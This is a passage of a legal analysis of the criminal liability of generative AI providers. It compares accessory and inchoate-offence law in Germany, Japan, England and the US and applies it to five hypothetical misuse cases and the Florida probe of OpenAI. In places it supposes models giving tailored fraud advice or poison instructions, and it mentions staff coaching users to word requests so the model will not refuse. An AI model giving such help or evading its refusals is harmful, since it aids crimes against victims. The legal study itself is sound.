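*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to sexual abuse images of children. In its basic scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and uses it to make realistic abuse images. Other versions change the facts, for example by having the provider host the model or store the results. Prosecutors from a Bavarian cybercrime office and legal scholars analysed each version separately, then met to resolve their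 differences.

They concluded that the user is the principal, and that the individual legally responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding. The company can't be, because German criminal law applies only to natural persons. Whether that individual has the required intent depends largely on the quality of the safeguards. If they are state of the art and reduce the risk to a tolerable level, aiding is unlikely. If they are absent or outdated, a court may infer that the person accepted the risk. The relevant moment is the download for a downloadable model and each request for a hosted one, so a hosted model's safeguards can be adequate at release and become inadequate later.

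The team concludes that a clause in the terms of use banning abuse images does not protect the provider, and may even help the prosecutor, because it shows that the provider foresaw them. The clause does show foresight, but it proves little about whether the provider accepted the images, since a provider that enforces its ban foresaw them just as clearly. An unenforced ban is better evidence of acceptance. Germany's Federal Court of Justice also limits liability for ordinary business conduct. Someone who merely thinks it possible that a customer will commit a crime is generally not an aider, unless the known risk was so high that the person was in effect backing a customer visibly inclined to offend.

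Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending German case against a provider of generative AI. The closest precedent they cite is from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had accessed abuse images through its internet service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year. Haimerl (2026), writing for the university, relates the argument to Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, with which users had spent weeks undressing people in photographs, some of them minors. Steffen Herbold, who led the research, doubted that restricting the tool to paying customers was an adequate safeguard.

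Abuse images are an unusually easy example when it comes to proving the downstream crime, because making the image is itself the crime. When a provider hosts the model, the offence takes place on the provider's own computers, and the log may contain both the request and the illegal image. A prosecutor does not have to find out what the user did next. Fraud, poisoning and murder happen elsewhere, and the Passau analysis of intent becomes relevant only after someone has proved that the crime occurred.

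### The Florida investigation

The gunman in the Florida State shooting on 17 April 2025 killed two men who worked at the university and wounded six other people. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that the accused, a student there, asked ChatGPT about weapons and timing, how Florida punishes school shooters, and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. Court filings in his case include more than 200 AI messages.

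He has pleaded not guilty, as AP's *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed* (2025) reported. His trial has been postponed again, from October 2026 to 8 June 2027, and WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* attributes part of the delay to unresolved questions about his mental state. The alleged principal may therefore still be untried when prosecutors decide whether to charge OpenAI, but they would not have to wait for his trial. The *Standefer* opinion lists Florida among the states whose legislation allows a helper to be convicted after the principal is acquitted.

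Uthmeier announced a civil inquiry into OpenAI in early April 2026 and the criminal investigation on 21 April. He conceded that he was "venturing into uncharted territory" (WKMG, *Florida's probe into OpenAI and the FSU shooting*, 2026). Later that month he extended the investigation to the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. The Capitolist reports that the suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body, possessing a gun and whether neighbours would hear a shot. The timing of those questions could matter, because advice received after a killing cannot have aided it.

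Florida's law on principals, section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes, makes a helper "a principal in the first degree" whether or not the helper was at the scene, as printed in the Florida House of Representatives' *Principal in first degree*. The law requires that a crime was committed or attempted. The shooting meets that condition, so the obstacle is the fault element. Florida's standard jury instruction requires that the helper consciously intended the criminal act to be done, and said or did something that was meant to assist it and did assist it.

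Uthmeier has described a looser inquiry. According to NPR, he told reporters that his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and that people should answer for it if they knew such attacks might happen and still put profit first. Knowing that attacks might happen is at most recklessness, and failing to do what one should have done may be only negligence. Neither means consciously intending that a student shoot people. Unless the subpoenas produce evidence very different from what is public, the principals law looks like a poor basis for charging OpenAI, and the recklessness or negligence charges that AFP's lawyers preferred would fit his theory better.

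OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available in public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. She added that the company gave the police information about the account after the shooting. Under a rule like Tally's, the public availability of the answers is not a complete defence, because they could still have made the attack easier. It is relevant to intent, however, since a product designed without any criminal aim could also give factual answers to questions about guns and crowds. According to Perry, Uthmeier replies that the questions together should at least have prompted a warning to the police. That may be a fair criticism of OpenAI's safeguards, but it accuses the company of an omission.

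The law Uthmeier proposed on 8 September 2026 would extend to companies with practical control over an AI system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. He announced it before the bill was drafted, and his office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend. Later news is mostly about Florida's separate civil suit against OpenAI, in which the state made another filing that month (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

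The available descriptions of the proposal differ slightly, but all assume that someone has committed a crime. *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* (Green, 2026) describes sanctions if chatbots "facilitate or commit crimes", while Uthmeier spoke of chatbots that "break the law", according to CBS News. One of the suggested penalties, payments to victims, makes sense only if there are victims. "Facilitate" could cover help that led to nothing, but no one has presented the proposal that way. If the legislature lowered the fault requirement but still required a crime, OpenAI would be easier to convict over the Florida State shooting, but a company that released a dangerous model that happened not to contribute to a crime would be no easier to convict than it is now.

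### The five cases under accessory liability

Accessory liability can apply in case A because a principal committed an offence and received practical help. It is no defence for the provider that the user would have managed without the model. The prosecutor still needs evidence that someone at the company intended to assist, and neither the conviction nor the log is evidence of that.

Case B is almost as strong, since the prosecutor does not need the user's name. An unknown principal makes the case somewhat harder, because the prosecutor must still prove everything that makes the event a crime, including the principal's state of mind. If a man dies of poisoning, the court has to rule out accident and suicide without hearing from the poisoner. The matching log may provide much of that proof if the user explained the plan to the model.

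In case C a prosecutor could cite the federal rule that it is enough for "someone" to have committed the crime, because almost certainly someone did. But that rule lets the prosecutor leave the offender unnamed after proving an offence, and here no particular offence has been proved. *Richardson v. United States* (1999) supports this objection. The Supreme Court held that jurors could not convict a man of running a continuing criminal enterprise unless they agreed on which particular violations he had committed, and jurors in case C could not agree on even one. The provider's knowledge is also no more specific than the evidence about its users. A court could conceivably accept the charge, but on Kadish's account it would be deriving guilt from an offence that nobody can identify.

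Case D depends on the line between preparation and attempt, which legal systems draw in different places. English law requires an act that is more than merely preparatory. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man had entered a school with a knife, rope and masking tape, and the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached any pupil. Under the Model Penal Code, a "substantial step" towards the crime is enough if it strongly confirms the person's purpose, and carrying such equipment near the intended scene can qualify. A provider that had intentionally helped Geddes could therefore be an accessory under the Code's test but not in England. If the police arrest the user earlier, with only a plan and a shopping list, there is no principal offence under either test, and the prosecutor would need an inchoate offence that covers the help itself.

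Accessory liability does not cover Case E, where the provider's testers only asked for help and wrote down the answers. Some American courts have upheld aiding convictions where the supposed principal was a government agent with no guilty intent, but in those cases the agent performed the outward acts of the crime. If a user later commits a crime with the released model, Case E becomes Case A or B, and the test results become evidence of what the managers knew. A German court might accept them as support for conditional intent, but an American court would probably still regard them as proof only of recklessness, which is not enough to make the managers accessories.

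## One service, many unknown offenders

A company that serves the general public usually has some criminal customers, and it usually knows that it does. To convict the company as an accessory, a prosecutor has to tie its help to a particular crime and prove more than a general awareness that some customers offend. Courts have dealt with both requirements in cases about file-sharing software, web hosting, social media, guns and internet access. Those decisions are the best available guide to how courts would treat an AI provider.

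### Software that anyone could download

In 2002 Isamu Kaneko, a Japanese programmer, began releasing a free file-sharing program called Winny on his website. Users could exchange files without a central server, and the program concealed who had sent them. In September 2003 two users broke copyright law, one by offering 25 video games over the network and the other two films. Prosecutors charged Kaneko with aiding them both. They could easily tie his help to particular crimes, because they knew who the users were, what they had shared and which version of Winny each had downloaded. The dispute was mainly about what Kaneko had to know and accept to be guilty.

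The Kyoto District Court convicted the software's author in 2006 and fined him 1.5 million yen because he released new versions knowing that people widely used such software to infringe copyright. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009, holding that the author of neutral software aids a crime only by recommending the software solely or mainly for unlawful use.

In *Case charged for accessoryship to violation of the Copyright Act* (2011), the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the acquittal but rejected the High Court's test as too narrow. It held that someone who releases a program can be guilty of aiding infringement in two situations. In the first, the provider knows of and accepts a specific and immediate risk of infringement. In the second, the provider knows and accepts that a wide range of users is highly likely to infringe, too many for their use to be "tolerated as exceptional". A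 general possibility of misuse is not enough, because punishing people on that basis would deter software development too much.

About 40% of the files on the network were copyrighted works that users were sharing without permission. The court held that, objectively, this was too much misuse to count as exceptional. But the majority was not convinced that Kaneko had realised how widespread the misuse was. He had read magazine articles that presented Winny as safe for infringers, and had downloaded many copyrighted files himself. However, the articles did not reliably show the scale of the infringement, he was mainly interested in whether the technology worked, and he had repeatedly told users not to share illegal files.

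Justice Takehiko Otani, dissenting, thought the warnings counted against Kaneko. He inferred that Kaneko posted them because he saw the risk, then kept distributing the program without doing anything to prevent misuse. A warning, like a ban in a provider's terms of use, does show that its author foresaw some misuse. But it is poor evidence of how much he foresaw, which is what mattered to the majority.

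A general-purpose AI model would probably not meet the objective part of this test. In the worked example of case C, only 1 in 1,000 of the users who seemed to be planning crimes went ahead, and they would be an even smaller share of all users. The court did not explain whether the tolerable share falls as the harm gets worse, though a country may tolerate far more music piracy than poisoning. A prosecutor could also focus on one feature instead of the whole product. If most people who upload strangers' photographs to an image editor want to make nude images of them, that misuse is not exceptional among users of that feature.

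Kaneko benefited from having no accurate figures on misuse. A provider that carefully measures misuse could not use the same defence, so the test gives providers a reason not to measure it. Japanese law also requires an illegal act by a principal, as Shimada notes in *Supreme Court Decision on the 'Winny' Case* (2012). The test therefore does not help a prosecutor who cannot prove that any user committed a crime.

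### A host for criminal customers

Kaneko asked users to obey the law, but the operators of CyberBunker, a data centre in a former NATO bunker in Traben-Trarbach, Germany, wanted customers whom other hosts would refuse. From 2013 to 2019 they rented servers to anonymous customers, who made more than 90% of their payments in Bitcoin. The operators promised to keep customers online "no matter what", unless the content involved child abuse images or terrorism. They left about 80% of abuse complaints unread and, for an extra fee, offered to help customers hide their internet addresses.

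After a police raid, a court in Trier established that people had committed 243,786 crimes, mostly drug sales, through three marketplaces that CyberBunker had hosted. This resembles case B on a much larger scale, because particular crimes were established but many of the offenders remained unidentified. Yet the court acquitted all eight defendants of aiding those crimes, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2023), upheld the acquittals.

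German law requires conditional intent for aiding, and that intent must relate to a sufficiently specific crime. The helper need not know the details, but must at least recognise and accept the crime's essential features, including what kind of wrong it is. When the marketplaces' users committed the crimes, the defendants did not know who had rented the servers or what the customers were doing with them. They accepted only that somebody might be using the servers for some sort of crime. Several found out later, but that could not turn their earlier help into aiding. Two days after the last sale listed in the charges, the group's leader learned that one site was a drug market.

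The BGH still upheld the operators' convictions for belonging to a criminal organisation, with sentences ranging from one year, suspended, to five years and nine months. Their business plan included continuing to host customers after learning of specific crimes, which the court held is aiding. Prosecutors only had to prove that the group aimed to commit such offences, and did not have to convict any member of one. But the membership offence requires more than awareness that a group's activities might lead to crimes, so it would be of little use against an AI provider that bans the offenders it finds.

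The trial court had also calculated that 83.86% of customers used their servers for crime. The appeal judges rejected the figure because it came from counting servers, not customers, on the single day of the raid. They still upheld the convictions because other evidence showed that criminals used most of the rented space throughout. A rough proportion could therefore help prove what the business was for, but not that the defendants intended to aid any particular crime.

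Because aiding requires a specific crime, a host that takes every kind of criminal and avoids learning what they do is, oddly, harder to convict of aiding than one that knowingly serves only drug dealers. The judgment cites German scholars who would accept less specific intent in cases like this. But the judges declined to relax the rule for online crime and left that decision to the legislature, which had already created a separate offence of operating criminal trading platforms.

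English law has a similar rule. In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), a man bought cutting equipment that thieves later used to break into a bank. The court held that to be guilty, he had to know they planned a crime of that type, and suspecting some illegal venture was not enough. English law also has an inchoate offence, considered in *R v Sadique*, for a supplier who expects one of several crimes without knowing which.

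The specificity rule matters most to an AI provider when misuse is varied. Someone who knows only that people misuse the model in many ways has not recognised any particular kind of crime. In case E, however, the tests might show that the model gives working instructions for a certain poison. The managers would then know what kind of crime to expect, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that someone committed it and that the managers accepted more than an ordinary business risk.

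### Three civil cases in the US Supreme Court

American judges have considered similar problems in civil suits, where the standard of proof is lower than in criminal trials. A theory of liability that fails in a civil suit is therefore a poor basis for a prosecution.

In 2017 a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the attack. The family argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it. But the family did not claim that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack, or that he had used them at all.

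In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the family's claim that the companies had aided an Islamic State attack. The Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (quoted in Just Security). The companies had offered Islamic State the same services as everyone else, and their recommendation algorithms handled its posts like any others. The attack was known, but the family could not tie the companies' help to it.

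The court left some room for other cases, suggesting that a company might help a terrorist group so systematically that it aids every attack the group carries out. It also allowed that some goods might be so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group could amount to aiding a foreseeable attack. A highly capable biology model might be such a product, but the court's example assumes a sale to a terrorist group, and an AI provider usually does not know when it is dealing with one.

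In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gunmakers over weapons that traffickers had taken to its drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits against gunmakers over criminal misuse of their guns. To avoid that bar, Mexico accused the companies of aiding illegal sales by dealers, so the Supreme Court had to apply the criminal law of aiding and abetting.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, had little doubt that such sales took place and that the gunmakers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any specific criminal transaction that the gunmakers helped with. It accused them of assisting unnamed rogue dealers. Kagan did not always require a specific transaction, but she held that such a broad accusation had to show pervasive, systematic and culpable help. The gunmakers mostly sold to wholesalers, who supplied both lawful and unlawful dealers.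 The gunmakers' alleged failure to police the dealers was an omission. Mexico also cited pistols with Spanish names and Mexican imagery, but those might appeal just as much to law-abiding buyers.

This is the closest precedent to case C. In both, some customers will almost certainly commit crimes, the company knows this, and nobody can identify a particular crime that it helped. To convict the provider in case C, a prosecutor would have to show that it culpably took part in the misuse as a whole, not only that the expected number of crimes was high.

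Record companies had much more specific evidence against Cox, an American internet provider. They sent it more than 160,000 notices about connections used to share music illegally. Cox kept serving some repeat offenders, and a jury ordered it to pay $1 billion. An appeals court later set aside the damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement. The Supreme Court then reversed the finding of liability, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. It held that contributory infringement requires intent, which a claimant can prove only by showing that the company induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Continuing to supply a particular customer who the company knows will infringe is not enough.

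Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, noted that Cox had discouraged infringement "by sending warnings, suspending services, and terminating accounts", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court rules internet providers are not liable for illegal piracy by users*. Otani had used Kaneko's warnings to show that Kaneko foresaw the misuse. Under American law, whether a company wanted the misuse generally matters more than whether it foresaw it.

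*Cox* may not protect an AI provider from prosecution, however. The Copyright Act has no express rule about helping others to infringe, and Thomas was reluctant to expand a liability that judges had created. But Congress did write such a rule for crimes, in the federal aiding statute. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability" (Axios, *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case*, 2026). She would have left room for ordinary aiding and abetting. The decision therefore leaves open whether a provider that keeps serving a known fraudster is an accessory to the next fraud. A German court following the reasoning in CyberBunker could well find that it is.

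### What Backpage did and FedEx did not

American prosecutors have sometimes found evidence that a company wanted its customers' criminal business. In 2018 the federal government seized Backpage, a classified advertising site, and charged seven people involved in running it. The charges included facilitating prostitution under the Travel Act, which is not an accessory law but requires a similar intent. According to Just Security, the main allegations were that staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before publishing them, and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. The company also allegedly limited the number of alerts it sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children, and pursued the prostitution market after its competitor Craigslist withdrew.

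The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty. In 2023 a jury convicted three other officers, but convicted one of them, co-founder Michael Lacey, only of money laundering. Many of the Travel Act counts concerned individual advertisements, so prosecutors had tied the company's help to particular customers and also gathered evidence about its purpose.

The case against FedEx went differently. In 2014 prosecutors accused it of distributing controlled drugs by delivering parcels for illegal online pharmacies. They said federal agencies and Congress had warned the company repeatedly, and that it kept shipping even after pharmacy owners were arrested and convicted. Its rival UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. FedEx went to trial before a judge without a jury, and the government dropped the case after four days.

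Just Security draws three distinctions between Backpage and FedEx. Backpage gave customers detailed help with the unlawful part of their business, while FedEx delivered parcels. Backpage's help was useful mainly to people selling illegal services, whereas FedEx treated online pharmacies like its other customers. Backpage also built its business around prostitution, but the pharmacies were a small part of FedEx's business.

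These are sensible signs of intention, but the FedEx case is weak evidence for them. The government did not explain why it dropped the case, and a dismissal sets no precedent. The judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who were in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. The case might have ended differently if FedEx had received a clear instruction to stop, so a provider that keeps a user's account open after the police have asked it to close the account has little reason to rely on the outcome.

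The provider in the five test cases serves everyone on the same terms and did not design its model for crime, so it is much closer to FedEx than to Backpage. It would look more like Backpage if an employee taught fraudsters to word requests so that the model would not refuse them, or if managers kept a safeguard switched off because scammers were good customers. In case E, releasing the model despite the test results resembles ignoring a warning. A jury would need more than that to infer that the provider intended to help criminals, such as a message in which a manager welcomes the extra business.

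Federal prosecutors seem to accept this distinction for now. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, told a conference on digital assets that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent generally should not be responsible for other people's misuse of those tools. But this was a policy statement. A later official could change it, and it does not bind state prosecutors such as Uthmeier.

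### Are tailored answers personal assistance?

Unlike Winny, Cox and FedEx, an AI model reads each request and writes an answer to fit it. If a user describes a lonely widow and asks how to win her trust and then her savings, a model that complies gives advice on deceiving that particular woman. An employee who knowingly wrote the same advice could be an accessory to the fraud.

A prosecutor could therefore argue that the model's answers are personal assistance, and that the provider should not escape liability by automating work that would incriminate its staff if they did it. Backpage's employees reworded advertisements to hide what customers were selling, and a model that rewords a scam email to get past a spam filter does much the same thing. *Taamneh* is also easier to distinguish because the algorithms in that case recommended material that users had written, whereas a chatbot writes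 the material itself.

The provider can reply that nobody at the company chose the answer or knew about it. Backpage's staff saw the advertisements they edited, whereas an AI provider's staff did their work before the user typed the request and offered every user the same model under the same rules. The model processed the widow's details, but that does not mean anyone at the company had her in mind.

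Courts can hold a company responsible for a chatbot's output without settling that issue. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the customer only had to show that the airline had failed to take reasonable care, not that it intended to mislead him.

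The provider's reply is convincing on intention, but it does not answer the prosecutor on the other obstacle, which is tying the help to a particular crime. Tailored answers make that much easier. Mexico could not match the gunmakers' conduct to a single illegal sale, but a chat log can contain both the user's plan and the model's advice for carrying it out. If investigators can then prove that the user followed the advice, as in cases A and B, the provider will struggle to argue that its help was too general to count.

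Tailoring could also matter to intention once an employee knows about the plan. Suppose a reviewer reads the conversation about the widow, realises that the fraud is real and deliberately leaves the account open. The provider would then be supplying the next step of the fraud to a known offender with a known victim, whereas Cox merely kept a connection running. An American jury might infer that the reviewer meant to help, although indifference or laziness would be a more natural explanation unless the company stood to gain.

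A provider can keep logs without reading them. CyberBunker's operators could inspect their customers' servers, but the court found no proof that they ever did and did not treat access as knowledge. Under the American doctrine of wilful blindness, however, a court can treat defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A provider that switched off a monitoring system because it kept finding fraud might meet that test, but the prosecutor would still need evidence that the provider intended to help. A provider that never set up any reviews would be harder to convict than one whose reviewers learn about particular plans, though it may have helped far more criminals.

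## Inchoate liability: helping with a crime that may never happen

In case D, the police arrest the user before the crime, so there may be no offence for the provider to be an accessory to. Inchoate offences avoid this problem because they cover the defendant's own step towards a crime, whether or not that crime happens. But most of them require the defendant to want the crime, which an ordinary AI provider doesn't. In England, Parliament dropped that requirement for some helpers in 2007.

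### Attempt, conspiracy and solicitation

People attempt a crime if they try to commit it and get beyond preparation. A user caught putting poison in a colleague's coffee is guilty of attempted murder, but the chatbot's provider is not, because it wasn't trying to kill anyone. An English prosecutor also can't charge the provider with attempting to aid the murder, because the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 excludes attempts to aid.

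A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. A user can plan a burglary in detail with a model, but the model is not a legal person and nobody at the company has agreed to anything. A supplier can join a customer's conspiracy without saying so, but knowing about the customer's crimes is not normally enough. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat people as conspirators merely because they had sold sugar and yeast they knew would end up in illegal stills. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. A provider that sells everyone the same subscription is closer to the sugar sellers than to the wholesaler.

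Solicitation means asking or encouraging someone to commit a crime, intending that they do it. A chatbot might urge a hesitant user to commit a crime, but the company would be guilty only if someone there intended the chatbot to encourage the crime.

In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the Supreme Court that solicitation is complete as soon as the encouragement occurs, but that aiding and abetting requires someone to carry out a wrongful act. Helaman Hansen had taken nearly $2 million from more than 450 noncitizens by falsely promising that they could become American citizens through adult adoption. Prosecutors charged him under a federal law against encouraging or inducing noncitizens to enter or stay in the country illegally, and he argued that the law banned too much ordinary speech. By seven votes to two, the court read the law as covering only intentional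 solicitation and facilitation of unlawful acts.

A man who urges a friend to rob a bank may be guilty of a federal crime even if the robbery never happens. If he hands over his car keys without encouraging the robbery, he usually isn't guilty unless it goes ahead. AI models sometimes encourage crimes, but they mostly provide help, as the man with the keys does.

### Why England changed its law

English law used to have the same gap, because the common law offence of incitement covered encouragement but not assistance. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, proposed a new scheme in July 2006, and Parliament adopted much of it the following year (Law Commission, *Assisting and Encouraging Crime/ Participating in Crime*).

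The Commission's 2006 report gives the example of a man who lends a van for a robbery. The police arrest the robber for something else before the robbery starts, so the lender goes free, although he has done everything he was going to do and only luck kept him from becoming an accessory. The Commission also argued that the police should not have to wait for a robbery before charging the person who supplied the van, since they increasingly learn about help before the crime takes place.

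According to the Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007), courts had also stretched the rules on accessories to make up for the narrowness of incitement. In one of its examples, a sports shop assistant sells a baseball bat to a customer, believing that the customer will probably use it to attack someone as well as to play baseball. The cases at that time suggested that if the attack took place, the assistant was guilty of assault, just like the attacker. The Commission wanted the assistant to be guilty only of assisting, unless he intended the attack.

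### Sections 44 to 50 of the Serious Crime Act

The three offences in Part 2 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* all require an act capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, but they differ in what the helper must intend or believe.

Section 44 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* requires an intention to encourage or assist the crime, and a court can't infer that intention merely because the assistance was foreseeable. Under section 45, the helper need only believe that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it. Section 46 covers a helper who believes that at least one of several crimes will happen but does not know which. The Act's official notes give the example of someone who lends a van believing that the borrower will commit either robbery or arson.

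Under section 49, the helper can be guilty even if nobody commits the anticipated crime and the help has no effect. If the user never read a provider's answer, the provider would not be an accessory under the traditional rule, but supplying the answer can be an offence under the Act if it was capable of assisting. The criminal lawyer Dennis Baker (2016), in *Conceptualizing Inchoate Complicity*, points out that helpers remain liable even if they then stop anyone from using their help. He calls this personal liability because the helper is guilty of a separate crime, not of a share in somebody else's. The maximum penalty is still generally the same as for the anticipated crime.

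Several of the Act's less prominent rules matter to an online service. An "act" includes a course of conduct, so a prosecutor could rely on the months a provider kept its service running and on what its managers came to believe during that time. It also includes a failure to take reasonable steps to discharge a duty, though the prosecutor would first have to show that the provider had one. An American company can commit these offences without doing anything in England if it knows or believes that the anticipated crime might take place at least partly there.

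Section 50 provides a defence for defendants who prove that they acted reasonably in the circumstances they knew about or reasonably believed to exist. The court must consider how serious the anticipated crime was, and any purpose or authority that the defendant claims. The Law Commission's 2006 report illustrated the need for such a defence with a motorist who moves over to let a speeding driver pass. The motorist knowingly assists the speeding, but few people would think that should be a crime.

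### The chemical supplier

Omar Sadique and a co-defendant allegedly ran a national business selling benzocaine, lignocaine and other chemicals as cutting agents, which dealers mix into drugs. Prosecutors charged them under section 46 with assisting the supply of class A or class B drugs, and did not have to prove any particular drug deal.

Before the trial, the defendants argued that section 46 was too vague to satisfy Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal offences to be reasonably clear. In *S & H v R* (2011), the Court of Appeal admitted that the provisions were "very complex" but rejected the argument because, on its interpretation, the section was neither vague nor uncertain.

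The court rejected the prosecution's suggestion that section 46 covers a supplier who believes only that a crime might happen, because the Act uses the word "will". The prosecutor must also list the crimes relied on, and the jury must find that the supplier held the necessary beliefs about any crime for which it convicts. But the supplier does not need to know who will commit the crime or who the victim will be.

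The judges also recommended a separate count for each crime on the list. But after a jury had convicted Sadique, a later panel held in *Regina v Sadique (Omar)* (2013) that a single count under section 46 can cover one or more offences.

Academic critics were harsher about the drafting. *Encouraging the Continuation of a Pre-Existing Offence Under the Serious Crime Act 2007* (2022), a case note in the *Journal of Criminal Law*, quotes a description of the offences as "both an interpretative nightmare and a prosecutor's dream". It adds that few later appeals have explored what the provisions mean. The MPs on the Justice Committee also called them "tortuous" in *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013), and blamed part of the complexity on Parliament's decision to create three offences instead of the two the Law Commission had recommended.

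A more worrying complaint for an AI provider was that section 46 makes criminals of lawful traders. The Court of Appeal replied that holding traders liable was nothing new, and cited *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959). In that case a weighbridge operator let a lorry leave a colliery after finding that it was overloaded, and the Coal Board was convicted of aiding the offence of driving it on the road. The reply is weak because the operator knew about one particular lorry and the offence took place. Neither is true of a trader who knows only that some customers will turn out to be criminals.

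Sadique's case did not test that situation, because the prosecution alleged that his business was wholly illegitimate. The business had no client list and no record of deliveries, and prosecutors said that all eleven customers the police traced were drug dealers. The court did say that the more legitimate customers the defendants could show, the less likely they were to have known about "the odd bad apple".

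### Failed help in American and German law

The Model Penal Code also covers help with a crime that never happens, but it requires a guiltier state of mind. Under Section 5.01(3), a person whose conduct is "designed to aid" another person's crime is guilty of attempting that crime, even if the other person never tries to commit it, as long as the conduct would have made the helper an accomplice had the crime happened. Judge Tally could have been guilty of attempted murder under this rule even if his brothers-in-law had turned back. The sports shop assistant would not be guilty, because the rule requires the helper to want the crime to succeed.

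Some states have adopted this rule, but federal law has no general equivalent. Congress has made it a crime to conspire to commit any federal offence and to solicit a violent felony, and it has criminalised attempts to commit many individual offences. It has also made it a crime to supply particular kinds of help.

German law is narrow in a different way. Section 30 of the Criminal Code punishes people who try to persuade someone else to commit a serious crime (one with a minimum sentence of at least a year in prison), or who agree or offer to commit one, but it does not punish an unsuccessful attempt to help. If someone in Germany plans a murder but abandons the plan before attempting it, a person who knowingly supplied the poison is not liable for aiding murder, though supplying it may break another law.

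The four systems combine the two choices, about the crime and about the helper's state of mind, in four different ways.

| | The helper must intend to assist | A less demanding state of mind can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must commit or attempt the crime | US federal law on aiding | German law on aiding |
| No one needs to attempt the crime | Model Penal Code § 5.01(3) | Sections 45 and 46 in England |

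### The five cases under inchoate liability

Parliament wrote the English offences for situations like Case D. In the earlier example, a reviewer reads a user's plan to defraud a lonely widow and deliberately leaves the account open. Under section 45, the reviewer is guilty if they believed that the user would go through with the fraud and that the model would help, even if they did not want it to succeed. They are still guilty if the police arrest the user the next morning, before the fraud happens. The company is guilty only if a senior manager also committed the offence. If nobody read the conversation, nobody had any belief about this user, so proving that the model helped would not be enough.

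A prosecutor could also use section 45 in cases A and B, where the crime did happen, to avoid having to prove that someone at the company intended to help.

In case C, a prosecutor bringing an accessory charge had to use the 99.995% figure in place of proof of an actual crime. Under section 46, the prosecutor can use it as evidence of what the managers believed. Suppose senior managers read in a memo that 10,000 users appear to be planning frauds or poisonings and that about ten will probably go ahead. The managers leave all the accounts open. A jury could conclude that they believed some of these crimes would happen and that the model would assist them. They could then be guilty even if every user happened to lose interest. Under the Model Penal Code, however, they would not be guilty, because they did not want any of the crimes to happen.

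Case E fails in all four systems. The managers know that the model will give help it should refuse, but the tests do not show that anybody will ask for that help and then use it to commit a crime. Under section 49, it is enough to believe that a crime will happen if certain conditions are met, so an English prosecutor might argue that anyone who wants to poison a relative will do so if the model explains how. But if the condition could be that somebody decides to commit the crime, almost any belief would be enough, including a hammer seller's belief that a customer who decides to kill someone with a hammer will do it.

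Baker thinks the Act's main shortcoming is that it does not cover recklessness, and he proposes a new offence of reckless participation. One of his examples is a person who sells a gun, foreseeing that the buyer might use it to kill. The managers in case E take a similar risk, though with customers they have never met. His offence would cover them only if it did not require a crime to follow.

### Does every provider believe that some user will offend?

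If section 46 can apply to the managers in case C, it seems to apply to nearly everyone who sells to the public. A mobile phone company, for example, believes that some of its customers will commit fraud by phone. AI providers publish reports about criminals they have caught using their models, so they would struggle to deny that they expect more. Since a supplier does not need to know who will commit the crime, a literal reading of the Act suggests that running any popular general-purpose model is an offence unless the provider has a defence.

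The Court of Appeal's remark about the odd bad apple doesn't solve this problem. The judges treated a large number of legitimate customers as a reason to doubt that the supplier knew about the illegitimate ones. An AI provider may have a far higher proportion of legitimate customers than Sadique did and still know that it has illegitimate ones.

A court could avoid the literal reading by requiring a belief about a particular customer or an identifiable group of customers. That would protect the phone company but not the managers in case C, who had a list of 10,000 suspicious accounts. This limit would be sensible, but the Act does not contain it. Unless a court adopts it, the provider has to rely on section 50.

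The defence should succeed for most providers. Almost all their users are law-abiding, their safeguards stop much of the misuse, and they could be sure of preventing the rest only by closing a service that millions of people use. The defence would be much weaker in case C, because the managers could have restricted or investigated the suspicious accounts without affecting anyone else. Two providers who hold the same belief about their users can therefore differ in liability under section 50 if they respond to that belief differently.

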